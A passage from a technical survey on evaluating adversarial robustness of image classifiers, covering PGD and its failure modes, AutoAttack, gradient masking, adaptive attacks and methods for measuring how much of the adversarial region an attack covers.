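Mądry and colleagues conjecture that no attack using only gradients of the loss will find much higher losses than PGD. They base this on the experiment with 100,000 restarts, in which the peaks of the loss had similar heights, though they allow that isolated higher peaks may exist. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) cites this conjecture as the reason PGD with random restarts became the standard reference attack for $L_\infty$.

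Some later evidence supports the conjecture. When Croce and Hein retested 49 models with a combination of four attacks, the only published robust accuracy they failed to lower came from a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps. Their combination reduced that model's accuracy to 52.84%, compared with 52.81% for the PGD variant.

However, the conjecture is about how high the loss gets, and a high loss doesn't always mean an error. A version of PGD that maximised cross-entropy left a CIFAR-10 model by Pang and colleagues with 89.48% robust accuracy. The same algorithm with a different loss, aimed at particular wrong classes, left it with 0.00%. The cross-entropy attack had no restarts, but restarts don't reliably close such a gap. In the earlier test of the region attack on digits, PGD fell far short even with 10,000 restarts.

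PGD with restarts is therefore a strong attack on models where its loss gives it useful gradients. The conjecture also doesn't cover attacks that work without gradients. On the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, Croce and Hein measured 88.56% accuracy under random search, slightly below the 89.3% measured earlier under PGD with 20 restarts.

### Losses whose gradients vanish

If $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ its probability, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

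$$(p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

Both terms shrink as the classifier becomes more confident. If the correct class's logit is 40 higher than the highest wrong one, that wrong class has a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. 32-bit floating-point arithmetic rounds 1 minus such a small number to 1, so $p_y - 1$ becomes exactly zero and the correct class's term disappears from the gradient. When one wrong class has nearly all the remaining probability, this already happens at a gap of about 17.

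The terms for the wrong classes stay nonzero at larger gaps, because 32-bit arithmetic can represent extremely small numbers, although it rounds them away when they are added to 1. These terms are still nonzero at a gap of 40 but become zero at a gap of roughly 90 to 100, or earlier if multiplication by small weights in the network's layers shrinks them further. Once the whole gradient is zero, PGD never leaves its starting point, so each restart only tests one more random point.

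An evaluator can detect this by counting the zeros in the gradient. One remedy, as in the earlier rescaling experiment, is to divide the logits by a constant. Another is to replace the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of a margin loss is the difference between two logit gradients and contains no probabilities. But it still grows and shrinks with the logits, so someone could in principle defeat it with an extreme scale. Croce and Hein therefore propose the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

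$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For logits of 50, 10 and 0, with the first class correct, the DLR is $-40/50 = -0.8$. Dividing the logits by 10 gives $-4/5$, which is the same value. Because this is true at every input, the gradient doesn't change either. The loss is positive only when the classifier is wrong, but it needs at least three classes, and the version that aims at a chosen wrong class needs four.

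The choice of loss mattered more than the step rule in Croce and Hein's tests on 43 models. The best version of ordinary PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin loss and 50.47% with DLR. Their improved step rule lowered these averages to 54.00%, 49.46% and 48.53%. The margin loss and DLR were similar on average, but on individual models the margin loss left robust accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and never more than 5 points lower.

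### Step size, number of steps and the point returned

A small step size can make part of the ball unreachable. With 40 steps of 0.01, the setting that Mądry and colleagues used on digits, a pixel can move at most 0.4. At $\varepsilon = 0.3$ its range can be 0.6 wide, and then a pixel that starts at one end can't reach the other. If the steps are too large, the attack can jump back and forth over a peak.

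Auto-PGD (APGD), Croce and Hein's improved version of PGD, starts with a step size of $2\varepsilon$ and halves it when progress slows. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 steps. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves it if the best loss hasn't improved since the last check and the step size wasn't halved at that check. After each halving, it continues from the best point so far. The evaluator chooses only the number of steps.

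APGD beat the best of six versions of PGD on 32 of the 43 models when using the cross-entropy loss and on 35 when using the DLR loss. The exceptions were mainly models with masked gradients, where a constant step size of $2\varepsilon$ worked best. Another remedy is to choose the step size at random. *WITCHcraft* (Chiang, Geiping and colleagues, 2019) reports that this gives better results than ordinary PGD on digits and CIFAR-10, with no extra computation.

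An attack can also stop too early. On the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, increasing the attack from 7 steps to 20 lowered robust accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%. *Indicators of Attack Failure* mentions two published defences whose original evaluations used only 7 and 10 steps. But a large number of steps doesn't prove much, because with a fixed step size the loss usually stops rising early. Checking whether the loss was still rising when the attack stopped is more informative.

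PGD can even find an adversarial input and then move away from it. A large step may carry it out of the adversarial region, or cross-entropy may be higher at a correctly classified point than at a misclassified one. An attack should therefore return the best point on its path, but *Indicators of Attack Failure* found that the PGD code in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, the four most-used Python libraries for attacks, returned the last point. A small wrapper that stores the best point fixes this without changing the attack.

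### Gradient masking and randomness

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways a defence can mask gradients. It may include an operation without a useful derivative, behave randomly, or run such a long computation that the gradient vanishes or explodes. Seven of nine defences from one 2018 conference relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

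Some operations, such as rounding, have no useful derivative. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. The derivative of the rounding is zero almost everywhere, so PGD gets no useful gradient, even though raising a pixel by 0.3 still raises the rounded value by 0.3. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) uses the real rounding to compute the output but treats it as the identity when computing the gradient. Other operations may need a different smooth approximation. "Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" gives examples in which using the approximation for both the output and the gradient worked much worse or not at all.

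For long computations, such as a loop that cleans up the image before classification, the attack can search over a new variable that maps only to images the loop leaves unchanged. It can then skip the loop when it computes gradients.

The same paper lists five symptoms of masked gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the gradients does better than one with access.
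- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial inputs where a gradient attack finds none.
- A larger budget doesn't increase the success rate.

Each symptom means that an attack did worse than it should have, given its advantages. The absence of these symptoms is only weak evidence that gradients are not masked. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample to the common assumption that the list is a sufficient test. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues that masking is a matter of degree and proposes metrics for it. Croce and Hein's test on the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues fits this view, since random search beat each of the gradient attacks, but only by about two points.

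If the model is randomized, the gradient from a single random draw can point in a poor direction. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradients from several draws at the same input. Croce and Hein use 20 draws per step.

Randomness can also make a model look less robust than it is, which a valid attack on a deterministic model can't do. Suppose a model mislabels an unchanged image on 1% of its evaluations. An evaluator who runs the model 100 times on that image and counts any error as a successful attack has a 63% chance of recording a success. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) avoids the problem by keeping the same random noise throughout a series of attacks. Croce and Hein instead average the results over five runs.

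### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combine four attacks in a standard ensemble called AutoAttack, which works without any tuning:

- APGD with cross-entropy, 100 steps.
- APGD with the DLR loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, 100 steps each.
- FAB, the minimum-norm attack described earlier, aimed at the same nine classes.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses only the model's outputs, with 5,000 queries.

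An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The table shows the robust accuracy of five models under each attack, in percent.

| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Mądry and colleagues, digits | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
| Wang and Zhang, CIFAR-10 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
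| Pang and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| $k$-largest activations, CIFAR-10 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The main reason to combine the attacks is that most of them sometimes fail badly. Across the 49 models, APGD with cross-entropy trailed the best attack on the same model by up to 89 points, Square Attack by up to 70 and FAB by up to 59, while APGD with DLR was always within 12 points. The attacks also succeed on different images, so the ensemble does almost two points better than its best member on Wang and Zhang's model.

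For randomized models, the ensemble uses EOT and leaves out FAB, because the adversarial inputs FAB finds lie so close to the class boundary that a little noise makes them fail. On seven of nine such models, the ensemble reduced robust accuracy to more than 10 points below the published figure.

### Choosing the target class

An untargeted attack pushes towards whichever wrong class currently has the highest logit, but no input in the permitted set may be classified as that class. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, aiming the DLR version of APGD at nine wrong classes in turn gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted version in 35 of 36 comparisons, once by 12.5 points. On digits, the untargeted version usually did better.

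Nine targets cover every wrong class in CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of those in ImageNet. AutoAttack targets the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, which aren't necessarily the easiest to reach. Suppose class A's logit is 2 below the correct class's, and the gradient of the difference has size 1. Class B's logit is 5 below, but the gradient has size 10. If the network were linear, the decision boundary with A would be at distance 2 and the boundary with B at 0.5.

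*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) introduces MALT, which chooses target classes by this estimated distance. MALT computes the estimate for the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, then targets the nine nearest using APGD with the DLR loss. In two of the paper's ImageNet examples, AutoAttack failed but MALT succeeded, by targeting the class with the 18th highest logit in one and the 52nd highest in the other.

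This works even if the networks aren't linear all the way to the boundary, as long as the order of the classes stays roughly the same. Melamed and colleagues prove a form of near-linearity for two-layer networks under strong assumptions about the data. On real robust networks, they found that the gradient changed little in random directions and more in adversarial ones. Their formula for the best target is exact for linear classifiers and $L_2$ changes. However, they tested MALT with $L_\infty$ budgets, for which the exact formula divides by the $L_1$ norm of the gradient instead.

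In the reported tests on nine robust models, MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke and lowered robust accuracy by up to 0.07 points more, which is at most 7 of 10,000 CIFAR-100 images or 3 of 5,000 ImageNet images. The larger gain is in speed. On an image that no attack breaks, MALT needs 1,900 passes through the network and AutoAttack needs 9,727, of which 5,000 are for Square Attack. In practice, MALT was 3.4 to 3.9 times faster on CIFAR-100 and about 5 times faster on ImageNet.

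These results don't show that the other attacks in the ensemble are unnecessary. MALT relies on a single gradient attack, and all nine models came from a leaderboard of robust models, where gradients are usually informative. On the model that keeps only the $k$ largest activations, APGD with DLR left 32.34% accuracy, while Square Attack left 20.44%. That model has only ten classes, so APGD tried every target, and choosing the targets differently wouldn't have helped.

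### Checking whether a search has failed

*Indicators of Attack Failure* turns these problems into six automatic checks.

| Failure | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No usable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it produces an error | BPDA |
| Unstable loss | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points within $L_2$ distance 0.001 | EOT |
| Lost success | The last point isn't adversarial, but an earlier one was | Return the best point |
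| Unfinished search | The last 10 steps still contributed at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
| Attack on the wrong model | The result fools a simplified copy of the model but not the real one | Attack the whole defence |
| Dead end | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Another loss |

The last check works because an unlimited permitted set includes images from every class, so it must contain an adversarial input. The first two checks come before the attack and use a small sample of inputs, because a full run would be pointless if either failed.

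The paper uses these checks to re-evaluate seven defences and six further models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. It concludes that the robustness claims for those six might be unreliable. It also reports a defect in AutoAttack, which returns the original input instead of its best attempt when it fails. This spoils tests of whether AutoAttack's results would fool a different model.

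The checks work like software tests and detect only known problems. Even if every check passes, a stronger attack may still exist, and only a proof can rule that out. The last two remedies are also hard to automate, because someone has to work out which part of the model stops the attack.

### Attacks fitted to one defence

Tramèr and colleagues did this by hand in their 2020 study of thirteen published defences. They read each paper and its code, guessed why the original evaluation might have failed, and built an attack to test the guess. They needed no new techniques. Their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original evaluations, because often only one or two components of a defence mattered and an attack could target those.

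Many of the original evaluations had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Against defences that try to detect attacks, Tramèr and colleagues often changed the goal of the search. They altered the input until the network's internal representation of it nearly matched that of an ordinary image from another class, which left little difference for the detector to pick up. They also found that combining a defence with adversarial training often gave less robustness than adversarial training alone, because the attack used during training was too weak.

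No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses, so Tramèr and colleagues think such work can't be automated. Yao, Bielik and colleagues automated part of it in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021). Their program, A³, first tries removing layers or applying BPDA to make the model easier to attack. It then builds a sequence of three attacks, choosing each for its success on images that the previous attacks failed on. To choose each attack, it tries 64 combinations of attack, loss and settings on 100 images, then repeatedly selects the best quarter and retests them on more images.

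One evaluation compared A³ with AutoAttack on 24 defences, after adding BPDA to AutoAttack so that it could handle operations without derivatives. On 10 of the defences, A³ broke an additional 3.0% to 50.8% of the images. The largest gain came on a defence that tries to detect attacked inputs. AutoAttack left it with 77.64% robust accuracy, while a sequence of three attacks discovered by A³ left 39.54% and a sequence of eight left 26.87%. The best attack in the defence's own evaluation had left 31.6%.

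Experts still did better than A³ on two other defences. On one that combines the $k$ largest activations with adversarial training, A³ left 2.31% when its designers withheld the kind of attack that had worked best, while Tramèr and colleagues left 0.16%. On another with a detector, A³ left 3.07% and Tramèr and colleagues left 0%. A³ can combine known techniques in new ways, but is limited to those its designers included.

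### Standard ensemble or fitted attack

The argument for a standard ensemble is that research groups can compare their models on the same test, so the results don't depend on how much effort someone put into attacking each one. Otherwise, a model that a skilled attacker spends a month on will tend to look weaker than one that nobody tries hard to attack. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack only as a minimum test for new defences. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), AutoAttack is still the standard tool of RobustBench.

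For adversarially trained models with ordinary architectures, the ensemble seems to be enough. On five such models from RobustBench, A³ measured robust accuracy between 0.08 points lower and 0.02 points higher than AutoAttack did. MALT's small gains also suggest this. However, A³'s search found only variations of APGD for these models, so this is evidence that known gradient attacks give similar results, and all of them could be missing the same errors.

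AutoAttack can even rank models wrongly when a defence is unusual. In tests by Yao and colleagues at $\varepsilon = 4/255$, it left an accuracy of 64.91% on an adversarially trained model that keeps only the $k$ largest activations, and 44.78% on a model by Mądry and colleagues. With its normal time limit, A³ lowered these figures only to 63.56% and 44.69%. With a limit of 30 seconds per image for each attack, it lowered the first model's accuracy to 17.70%, which is 27 points below the second model's accuracy under the normal limit. The longer attack took 38 hours, compared with less than 3 for AutoAttack.

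Running the same test on every model therefore gives comparable scores only if the test overestimates robustness by about the same amount on each. Masked gradients break this condition because the test overestimates robustness more on a model that masks its gradients.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly concerns weaker substitutes for the full ensemble. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and cut the steps from 100 to 40 to save computation, and its robust accuracy figures were about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's. That difference hardly matters when every model in a comparison is attacked the same way, but it could decide a close comparison with published scores.

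In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), giving PGD three random starts raised its success rate on vision transformers and on CLIP models, which link images to text, but did not change the outcome of the comparison between the two kinds of attention. A single run can therefore rank similar models correctly while overestimating the robustness of all of them.

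Some recent papers don't test with AutoAttack. Khan and colleagues, for example, describe it but test their own models only with FGSM, PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack. Their best digit classifier kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at $\varepsilon = 0.20$. They say this robustness is empirical and not certified, so a stronger attack might well lower the figure.

The full ensemble may still overestimate the robustness of defences that clean an image with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classifying it. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, cites work by Kassis and colleagues that links the failures of such defences to incorrect gradients. AutoAttack would have the same problem, since three of its four attacks need gradients. The review is only weak evidence, because it misstates AutoAttack's results. It says AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of more than 50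 models by over 10 points, but the drop was that large for only 13 of 49 deterministic models and 7 of 9 randomised ones.

A better loss may make parts of the ensemble unnecessary. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the BETA attack, which optimises the classification margin instead of a proxy such as cross-entropy, matched AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ with a standard optimiser and no restarts. This simplifies testing, but it doesn't help against a defence that also hides the gradient of the margin.

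An evaluator can report both the ensemble's score, which allows comparison with other models, and the lowest robust accuracy that any valid attack reached, which is the best estimate of the model's own robustness. If the two are far apart, the model's rank under the ensemble means very little.

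## Measuring how much of the adversarial region an attack covers

Consider a classifier that takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and classifies the original input $(0, 0)$ correctly. The permitted set is the square where both numbers lie between −1 and 1. The classifier is wrong wherever $x_1$ is 0.5 or more, which is 25% of the square, and wherever $x_2$ is −0.9 or less, which is 5%. These two strips overlap on 1.25% of the square, so the adversarial region covers 28.75%.

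The closest adversarial input is $(0.5, 0)$, at distance 0.5. As in the earlier example with two intervals, an attack that returns only this point is perfectly effective but misses the other region. Repairing the first strip would raise the robust distance to 0.9, but the classifier would still be wrong on 5% of the square.

A finite list of points has no area, so an attack that is maximal in the strong sense has to return a description of the whole region, such as a set of boxes. Coverage is the share of the adversarial region that the description includes. A box equal to the first strip covers $25/28.75$, or 87%, of the region.

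### Estimating the failing share by sampling

The simplest way to measure the region's size is to classify random points from the permitted set. With 1,000 points from the square, the estimate will usually be within 3 percentage points of 28.75%. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) describes a more general measure, the probability that a change drawn from a chosen distribution produces an adversarial input.

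The results depend strongly on the choice of distribution. If the changes in the example follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 in each coordinate, instead of being spread evenly over the square, the failing share falls to about 5%. The second strip on its own then accounts for about 2% of the failures instead of 13%. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) deals with the common case in which nobody knows the right distribution.

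Random sampling is a poor way to measure the adversarial region when failures are rare. In *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, Olivier and Raj (2022) say that the adversarial part of an $L_2$ ball is far too small to estimate by drawing random points. For example, if a linear classifier takes images with 3,072 colour values, the size used in CIFAR-10, and the class boundary is half the perturbation budget away from an image, the classifier fails on about $10^{-194}$ of the ball's volume. Random sampling would almost never find that region, but a gradient attack reaches it in one step.

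Multi-level splitting can estimate much smaller probabilities than plain sampling. *PRoA* (Zhang, 2022) credits Webb and colleagues with applying it to this problem. The method first estimates how often the classifier's margin falls below an easy threshold. It then continues from the samples that passed and estimates how often they pass a harder threshold, and so on. Multiplying these frequencies gives the final estimate. For example, nine stages that each succeed one time in ten give a probability of one in a billion. But the samples can all drift into the adversarial region that is easiest to reach and miss other adversarial regions.

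Another approach searches for the regions one by one. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) applies it to a handwritten-digit classifier under random noise. The method finds the most likely failing point, which is the closest one in $L_2$ when the noise is equally strong in every direction. It then cuts away everything beyond a flat surface through that point and searches again. In the two-strip example, the first search returns $(0.5, 0)$ and cuts away the first strip. The second returns $(0, -0.9)$, and after its cut no failing points remain. So a perfectly effective attack can find both strips if the regions it has already found are excluded from each new search. In more complicated cases, a cut may also remove a separate region behind it. Each search also requires solving a mixed-integer program, which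 limits the method to networks that exact solvers can handle.

### Counting failures and enclosing them

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, count failing inputs exactly by repeatedly halving the permitted set. They use a verifier to check whether each piece contains an input on which the network fails, and whether it contains one on which it doesn't. If either answer is no, they stop splitting that piece. In their worked example, a network with two inputs, each recorded to two decimal places, fails on 8,951 of 10,201 points, or 87.7%.

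This counting problem is #P-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case. Exact counting takes too long to be practical, even for small networks. For networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, it took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five inputs, it didn't finish within 24 hours.

The approximate method, CountingProVe, repeatedly cuts the input region in two so that about half of the failing points it has sampled fall on each side. It keeps one side at random after each cut and stops when the remaining piece is small enough to count exactly. Each failing point has a one-in-two chance of being kept at each cut, so after $s$ cuts the remaining count times $2^s$ is correct on average. A single estimate can be far too high, so the method scales each one down slightly and keeps the lowest from 350 runs. This gives a lower limit on the number of failing points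 that holds with at least 99% probability. Counting the correct inputs in the same way gives an upper limit.

Marzari and colleagues tested this on ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance with five inputs each. After four hours, they had narrowed the failing share of one network to between 2.35% and 5.22%. They suggest using such counts to choose the safest model, but all five intervals they report for these networks include 3%, so the intervals can't be used to rank the networks.

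Plain sampling would have done better here. A million random inputs would estimate a failing share of 3% to within about 0.03 percentage points, and networks this small can classify that many in seconds. The better reason to use exact counting is that it lists the failing pieces. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) points out that a verifier's "unsafe" result can mean one small area of failure or many widespread ones, and proposes a faster method that lists areas with a probabilistic guarantee.

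An evaluator can also bound the adversarial region with two simpler shapes, an inner approximation that contains only adversarial inputs and an outer approximation that contains all of them. In the two-strip example, suppose a verifier proves that the classifier always fails when $x_1 \ge 0.6$, and that it can fail only when $x_1 \ge 0.4$ or $x_2 \le -0.8$. The inner shape takes up 20% of the square and the outer one 37%, so the adversarial region's share lies between those figures. The inner shape therefore covers at least $20/37$, or 54%, of the adversarial region, and its true coverage is 70%.

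*Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks (Full Version)* (2023) builds inner approximations from polytopes, shapes with flat faces. It bounds the network with linear functions, adjusts the polytope to increase its volume, and splits the input region where it needs more precision. *PREMAP* (2024) also computes outer approximations, but notes that these can't prove that at least a given share of inputs produces a certain output, because they may include inputs that produce a different one. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (2025) lets the user ask for a description that covers a chosen share of the region. The number of splits can still grow exponentially in the worst case.

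### PARADE

These methods start from the whole permitted set, which is hopeless for images. PARADE starts from adversarial inputs that an ordinary attack has already found. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, describe how it turns them into a box on which the classifier always gives the same wrong answer:

1. Run attacks many times on one image, aiming at one wrong class, and collect thousands of successes.
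2. Fit the smallest box that contains them all. It will usually contain some correctly classified points too.
3. Ask a verifier for a linear function that never exceeds the wrong class's lead over the other classes anywhere in the box. If its lowest value in the box is positive, every point in the box is adversarial and the search ends.
4. Otherwise, shrink the box until the function's lowest value has risen by a set amount, removing as little total width as possible. Then go back to step 3.

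The box shrinks gradually because the verifier's function is less accurate on a large box than on a small one. Requiring a positive value immediately would often remove points that the verifier could prove adversarial a few rounds later. In the experiments with pixel changes, the first round reduces the shortfall by only 1%, and later rounds reduce it by more.

Suppose a classifier on the unit square is wrong wherever $x_1 + x_2 > 1$, and the successes fit in a box from 0.2 to 1 in both coordinates. The function $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ has its lowest value, −0.6, at the corner $(0.2, 0.2)$, so the box includes points the classifier gets right. PARADE might end with a box from just above 0.5 to 1 in both coordinates, with an area of about 0.25, or one from 0.2 to 1 in the first coordinate and from just above 0.8 to 1 in the second, with an area of about 0.16. Both have the same total width, which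 PARADE maximises for pixel changes because a linear program can do that quickly.

On its largest CIFAR-10 network, with about 62,000 neurons, PARADE produced a proven box in all 36 cases at an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.008. Each box took about two minutes to produce, and the median box contained about $10^{573}$ adversarial images. A simpler version that shrinks every side by the same amount succeeded in 26 cases, with a median of $10^{380}$ images.

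Even $10^{573}$ images are a tiny part of the permitted set. If the images have whole-number colour values from 0 to 255, the budget lets each value move by up to 2 in either direction. The permitted set then has about $5^{3072}$, or $10^{2147}$, images, and the box contains about one in $10^{1574}$ of them. The box could still cover much of the adversarial region if that region is also tiny, but nobody knows how large it is.

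PARADE also handles rotations, scaling and similar changes by searching a space of three or four parameters, such as the angle of rotation, and then bounding the number of images that the parameters can produce. For one combination of these changes on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, the median region contained between $10^{599}$ and $10^{1173}$ images.

The proof matters because a region that has only passed a sampling test can still contain parts where few points are adversarial. Dimitrov and colleagues built 24 regions for a digit classifier in which, on average, 95.5% of sampled points were adversarial. They then sampled a box at the corner of each region nearest the original image, with sides a tenth as long as the region's. In 14 of the 24 corners, fewer than half of the samples were adversarial, and in 9 none were. In a region with three parameters, such a corner is only 0.1% of the volume,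 so it has almost no effect on the region's average.

### A box that cannot be enlarged

In the two-strip example, the boxes that fill the two strips can't grow in any direction without including a correctly classified point. Both are maximal, meaning that no larger adversarial box contains them, but the box in the first strip is the largest and the other is only a fifth of its size. PARADE's greedy shrinking doesn't guarantee that the box it finds is maximal or that it is the largest.

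In *Maximal Robust Neural Network Specifications via Oracle-guided Numerical Optimization*, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen study the same distinction for boxes on which the classifier is always right. They call such a box maximal if widening any side would include an adversarial input, and they look for the largest of the maximal boxes. Their system, MaRVeL, proposes a box, runs an accurate verifier to find the points in it nearest to being misclassified, and uses the gradients there to decide which sides to move.

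On a problem with two inputs, where a grid search could find the best possible boxes, MaRVeL's boxes had 93% of the optimal average diameter. Earlier methods reached at most 26%, because their looser verifiers made them stop before their boxes reached the class boundary. On image and malware data, MaRVeL's boxes were 5.1 times as wide as those of earlier methods on average, but took 19.9 times as long to compute.

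A large correct box also limits where adversarial inputs can be. In the two-strip example, the largest correct box has $x_1$ below 0.5 and $x_2$ above −0.9, and everything outside it is adversarial. This box fills 71.25% of the square. The largest correct $L_\infty$ ball around the original input fills only 25%, because the distance to the nearest error limits its size in every direction. For a real network, the space outside a correct box usually also contains many correctly classified points, so it is only an outer approximation of the adversarial region.

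### Why volume misleads in many dimensions

If one box is 1% wider than another in each of 3,072 dimensions, its volume is $1.01^{3072}$, or about $2 \times 10^{13}$, times as large. Comparing volumes therefore makes differences between methods look enormous. PARADE's median of $10^{573}$ images is $10^{193}$ times the simpler version's $10^{380}$, but this is about 16% more room for each of the 3,072 colour values. An average width per coordinate is much easier to interpret.

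Volume also depends almost entirely on the largest permitted changes. In 3,072 dimensions, all but about $4 \times 10^{-14}$ of a ball's volume lies within 1% of the radius from its surface. If a classifier were wrong on every change smaller than 90% of the budget, except in a tiny area around the original input, and right on all larger ones, its failing share would be only about $10^{-141}$. A classifier with errors only at the very edge of the ball could have a far larger share.

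Boxes also fit many shapes badly. In the PARADE example with the unit square, the largest adversarial box covers half of the triangular adversarial region. In ten dimensions, the largest box covers only 0.04% of the same kind of region, cut from one corner of the unit cube. A method that returns one box can therefore find the largest one and still have very low coverage. PARADE has an optional final step that builds a larger shape with more faces, but this step takes more time.

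### Angles, directions and wrong classes

Olivier and Raj measure how much freedom an attack needs, rather than the volume of the adversarial region. For $L_2$ changes, they choose a random direction and find the smallest angle around it within which a restricted version of PGD succeeds with changes of the full size $\varepsilon$. The average of this angle over 100 random directions is the input's adversarial sparsity. For $L_\infty$ changes, they start from a random corner of the permitted cube and count how many coordinates, taken in random order, the attack must be free to alter to succeed.

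An undefended CIFAR-10 network had an average $L_2$ sparsity of 0.180 radians, or about 10 degrees, at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. An adversarially trained network of the same type averaged 0.553 radians, or about 32 degrees. In $L_\infty$, the attack needed about 57 coordinates on the undefended network and 277 on the trained one. These numbers are much easier to work with than $10^{-194}$. For the linear classifier with its boundary at half the budget, the sparsity is 30 degrees.

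But for any linear classifier in many dimensions, the sine of this angle is almost exactly the robust distance divided by $\varepsilon$, so sparsity adds no information beyond what a good minimum-norm attack provides. It can add information only when the boundary curves or the adversarial region has several parts.

Olivier and Raj use sparsity to re-examine defences that strong attacks reduce to 0% robust accuracy. They point out that a defence could remove 99% of the adversarial changes around every input and still score 0%. Compressing images as JPEGs raised the $L_\infty$ sparsity from 56.8 to 80.9, and smoothing them raised it to 77.7, but neither defence raised the $L_2$ sparsity. They conclude that these defences protect against some $L_\infty$ changes. The evidence isn't conclusive, because they measure sparsity with PGD, and anything that makes PGD fail more often raises the result.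 They used approximate gradients to reduce this risk.

Average sparsity is also hard to compare between robust models because it includes only the inputs that the attack can break. One adversarially trained model had 47.2% robust accuracy in $L_\infty$ and a sparsity of 277, while a stronger one had 65.8% and 202. Olivier and Raj suggest that the stronger model has probably become robust on the inputs that were already nearly robust, which leaves the most vulnerable ones in its average. The mean distance over successful attacks has a similar selection problem.

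An evaluator can also count the separate directions that lead to an error. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for a small adversarial change to each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, then repeatedly for the smallest one at right angles to those already found, for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly with each new direction, and the boundary also stayed fairly close in most random directions between the 50. The changes were still hard to see at the 50th direction for a network with ordinary training, but became noticeable at around the 20th for an adversarially trained one.

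If the boundary were a single flat surface, the smallest change would be perpendicular to it, and no change at right angles to that one would reach the boundary. Finding fifty directions therefore suggests that the boundary bends around the image or that there are several boundaries nearby. The search can still miss whole regions. In the two-strip example it finds both strips, but if the second strip were at $x_1 \le -0.9$, exactly opposite the first, the second search would find nothing.

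Paiton and colleagues also counted how many different wrong classes appeared among the 50 directions. Adversarial training increased this number for most images, even though it moved the boundary farther away. The count is easy to compute and understand, but two unrelated regions of the same class count as one.

### The permitted set decides what there is to cover

In the two-strip example, a box equal to the first strip covers 87% of the adversarial region. If the budget falls from 1 to 0.8, the second strip is no longer in the permitted set, and the same box covers the whole adversarial region. High coverage at one budget or in one norm therefore gives no information about errors outside that permitted set.

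Hagai and Weiss (2024), in *On Adversarial Training And The 1 Nearest Neighbor Classifier*, took a CIFAR-10 model from the RobustBench leaderboard that was trained to withstand $L_\infty$ changes of up to 8/255. They allowed any change with an $L_2$ size of up to 1.74, the $L_2$ size of a change that moves every colour value by 8/255. The model's robust accuracy fell below 5%, and the altered images still looked almost identical to the originals.

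Hagai and Weiss describe the new changes as only slightly different from the old ones, which is true of their appearance. However, the new ball contains the entire old cube and, ignoring the limits on pixel values, has about $10^{966}$ times its volume. Its radius is about 3.5 times the leaderboard's $L_2$ radius of 0.5. The result shows that a search covering the entire $L_\infty$ set would have missed a great many errors that people can't easily see, though it doesn't refute the model's $L_\infty$ claim.

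They also tested 69 models from the same leaderboard. Almost all had lower $L_2$ robust accuracy than a nearest-neighbour classifier, which simply gives each image the class of the most similar training image. In a separate test on 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, they compared this classifier with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, with settings tuned for each pair:

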